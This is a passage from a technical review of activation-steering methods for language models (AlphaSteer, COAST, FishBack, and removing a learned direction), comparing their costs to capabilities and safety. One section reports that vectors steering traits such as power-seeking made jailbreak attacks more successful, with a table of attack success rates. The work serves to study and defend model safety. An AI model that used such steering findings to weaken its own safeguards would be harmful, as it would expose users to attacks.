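| Qwen2.5-7B | 29.4% | 16.3% | 9.8% | 1.5 | 1.2 |

At these settings, Qwen2.5-7B was the only model on which AlphaSteer lost more MMLU accuracy than gated addition. But AlphaSteer removed less toxicity than gated addition on every model, so these settings don't compare the methods at equal safety. When Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues varied the strength and plotted the whole trade-off, gated steering did better on all three models, by the widest margin on Qwen2.5-7B. On that model, even ungated addition did better than AlphaSteer, with lower toxicity (14.2%) and a smaller MMLU loss (1.1 points).

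They blame overfitting. AlphaSteer fits a full matrix with millions of entries, while the gate needs only one vector and a constant per layer. The small sample also weakens the constraint, since 32 activations can span at most 32 dimensions. The result is therefore a reason for caution about using a null-space constraint with little data, but it doesn't establish which method is better in general. A developer with thousands of varied harmless examples is closer to Sheng and colleagues' conditions.

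### Reaching the same change with less damage

The remedies described so far do not reduce the damage when an input receives the edit, including when a detector flags a harmless input by mistake. COAST, the method of Nguyen and colleagues, changes the edit itself. Given an activation h and a target direction d, both scaled to length 1, it computes a new activation x, also of length 1, that has a chosen cosine with d. Many activations meet these conditions, and COAST selects the one with the least collateral damage.

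To define that damage, take any other feature with direction f. The edit changes its readout by f·(x − h). Squaring this change and averaging over features gives:

damage = (x − h)ᵀ Σ (x − h)

Here Σ is the average of ffᵀ. The features are unknown, so Nguyen and colleagues estimate Σ from activations on ordinary text. This gives the same δᵀΣδ score they use to predict damage.

For example, let d = (1, 0, 0) and h = (0, 0.6, 0.8), and suppose the model relies heavily on the second entry, so that Σ has 1, 100 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The desired cosine is 0.6. Rotating h straight towards d gives (0.6, 0.48, 0.64), with a damage of 1.83. The activation (0.6, 0.6, 0.53) has the same length and the same cosine with d, but its damage is only 0.43, because it keeps the second entry fixed and reduces the third instead.

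Differences in steering strength could explain much of the strong correlation between this score and accuracy, so the correlation doesn't by itself show that COAST is a powerful remedy. Comparing COAST with plain rotation is a stricter test, because both reach the same cosine and only COAST uses the weights in Σ.

On that test, the benefit is small. Averaged over six benchmarks and a range of strengths, the two methods' accuracy differed by at most 0.33 points on each of four models, and COAST was slightly worse on two. With COAST, steering success rose by up to 2.1 points on three models and fell by 0.7 on the fourth. COAST scored 0.3 to 2.3 points higher on GSM8K for every model, which may be a real benefit for longer answers.

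Both methods do much less damage than plain addition. Nguyen and colleagues report that COAST was up to 20 points more accurate than addition at equal steering success. Plain rotation nearly matches COAST, so most of that gain probably comes from controlling the angle. Aparin and Gaintseva found that restoring the length after plain addition had little effect, so length alone is unlikely to explain the gain.

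### Using the model's own sensitivity

A direction along which activations vary widely isn't necessarily one that the later layers respond to. FishBack, from Wang and colleagues, measures the response itself:

G = JᵀCJ

J describes how a small change at the steered layer alters the final activation. C is the covariance of the output vectors of the possible next tokens, weighted by each token's current probability. G, known as the Fisher metric, is the variance part of the curvature. The quantity ½δᵀGδ approximates how far an edit δ moves the next-token probabilities.

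If q is the direction along which the target concept rises fastest, the edit that raises it by ρ with the least total movement is:

δ = ρ G⁻¹q / (qᵀG⁻¹q)

Suppose G has 100 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, q = (1, 1) and ρ = 1. Moving straight along q gives the step (0.5, 0.5), with damage of 12.6. The formula gives about (0.01, 0.99), which raises the concept by the same amount with damage of 0.5.

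Second-order optimisers use the same matrix during training to take shorter steps in directions where the loss curves sharply. They are therefore a remedy for the high curvature that Yu and colleagues warned about, and FishBack is their counterpart for steering. PCGrad instead addresses conflicting gradients.

Wang and colleagues report that FishBack reduced unwanted change in Llama-3-8B and Qwen3-8B by a median factor of 1.8 to 3.6, depending on which of five standard steering methods it was compared with. It did better than each method in 69 to 88% of cases. But it takes a few hundred partial runs of the model for each case, while adding a fixed vector takes almost no computation.

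The tests covered only verb forms, so they don't show whether FishBack would preserve arithmetic when the target is refusal, which affects a whole answer and not just the ending of a word. The metric also measures only the effect on the next token, so an edit that has little measured effect at one position may still disrupt a later step of a solution.

Both methods can fail to protect capabilities that their reference inputs don't use. COAST moves the change into directions that its reference text seldom uses. If that text comes without images, those directions will include ones used only for reading signs, and COAST may put more of the change there. FishBack computes its metric on the current input, so it avoids this problem if the developer recomputes the metric for each image. The problem would return with a direction averaged over text prompts.

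### Removing the harmful part of a vector

Sometimes the unwanted cost of steering is a loss of safety. Li, Fastowski and colleagues found that vectors built for other traits could make simple attacks more successful. Li and Kasneci (2026), in *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, show that removing one learned direction u, of length 1, from such a vector eliminates most of this cost:

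v* = v − (u·v)u

The method finds the new vector u by minimising a safety loss under two constraints. u must steer nearly as well as the old vector, and it must not make the model refuse harmless prompts more often. The method adds the safety loss and a loss for each constraint in a weighted sum, and raises a constraint's weight whenever u violates it.

The table gives the average success rate of attacks while vectors steered the models on three traits, including power-seeking and self-awareness:

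| Vector | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 24.5% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Original | 35.0% | 26.8% | 12.5% |
| Usual refusal direction removed | 33.6% | 18.8% | 10.8% |
| Learned direction removed | 15.7% | 7.5% | 2.3% |

The usual refusal direction accounted for only a small part of the damage on two of the models. This fits the earlier evidence that cosine similarity with the refusal direction poorly predicts side effects. On the Qwen models, removing the learned direction more than undid the damage, making attacks less successful than they were without steering.

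Part of this result follows from geometry. To first order, adding a vector v changes the safety loss by g·v, where g is the gradient of that loss, so removing the component of v along g always makes this change zero. The steered behaviour survived the removal, which is more informative because it means that the behaviour and the safety loss depend on mostly different parts of the vector.

### Are capability costs as separable?

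A developer could apply the same algebra to capabilities. Removing a safety vector's component along the gradient of the reading loss would eliminate the slope term for reading. If the cosine between the vector and the gradient is 0.3, this removes 9% of the vector's squared length and shortens it by only about 5%.

Protecting many abilities can remove much more of the vector. If ten mutually perpendicular gradients each have a cosine of 0.3 with the vector, removing its components along them leaves only 10% of its squared length. Restoring the original strength would mean multiplying what is left by about 3.2, which would increase the damage from curvature tenfold if the curvature per unit of length stayed the same. If the cosines were instead near 0.016, as for unrelated directions, protecting against 100 gradients would remove less than 3% of the squared length. The actual loss depends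 on overlaps that nobody has measured for a broad set of capabilities.

Damage to capabilities is probably harder to isolate than damage to safety. A refusal usually shows in the first few words, and Li and Kasneci needed only four tokens of each answer to measure it. Reading a sign depends on which letters it contains and where they are, so the gradient probably points in different directions for different images. An average gradient would miss much of that variation.

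However, Sinii and colleagues raised a GSM8K score by 21 points with constant vectors, so at least part of mathematical performance responds consistently when the same shift is applied to every input. Most of the variation in the side effects that Ong and colleagues measured also followed a single pattern, ranging from terse to elaborate answers. If terseness causes part of an arithmetic loss, removing the component that produces terseness could recover that part.

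Azizi and colleagues reduced curvature by removing a few steep directions, which suggests that curvature may be partly separable too, but they measured it only for the steered behaviour. A gradient calculation doesn't identify these directions, so a vector with no slope for a task can still damage performance on that task when the steering is strong.

A direct test would apply Li and Kasneci's procedure to capabilities. The developer would minimise the loss on reading and arithmetic while keeping the safety effect, then test the cleaned vector on abilities not used to choose the direction. If those abilities also recovered, the capability loss would be separable from the safety effect in a useful sense, but if only reading and arithmetic recovered, the procedure would have moved the loss to other abilities.

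### The remedies compared

| Remedy | Cause it addresses | Evidence | What remains exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional steering (CAST) | Full edits on harmless inputs | MMLU unharmed on Qwen2.5-7B, but zero on both mathematics tests in another set-up | Any harmless task that the detector mistakes for a harmful one |
| Dynamically scaled steering | Uniform strength on every token | Less toxicity at similar MMLU loss on three models | Tokens with a wrongly high gate value; weak edits elsewhere |
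| AlphaSteer | Edits on activations like the harmless sample | Mathematics scores at most two points lower on three 7- to 9-billion-parameter models; weaker results with 32 sentences per set | Inputs and token positions missing from the sample |
| NullSteer | The same, with images | MM-Vet totals from 1.4 points lower to 1.7 higher | Reading and other skills that the totals can hide |
| COAST | Changes along heavily used directions | Up to 20 points more accurate than addition, but close to plain rotation | Abilities that the reference text seldom uses |
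| FishBack | Changes that move the output most | 1.8 to 3.6 times less unwanted change, for verb forms | Later tokens; safety behaviours and capability scores untested |
| Removing a learned direction | A slope shared by many inputs | Attack success back near or below its unsteered level on three models | Losses left out of the objective; curvature under strong steering |
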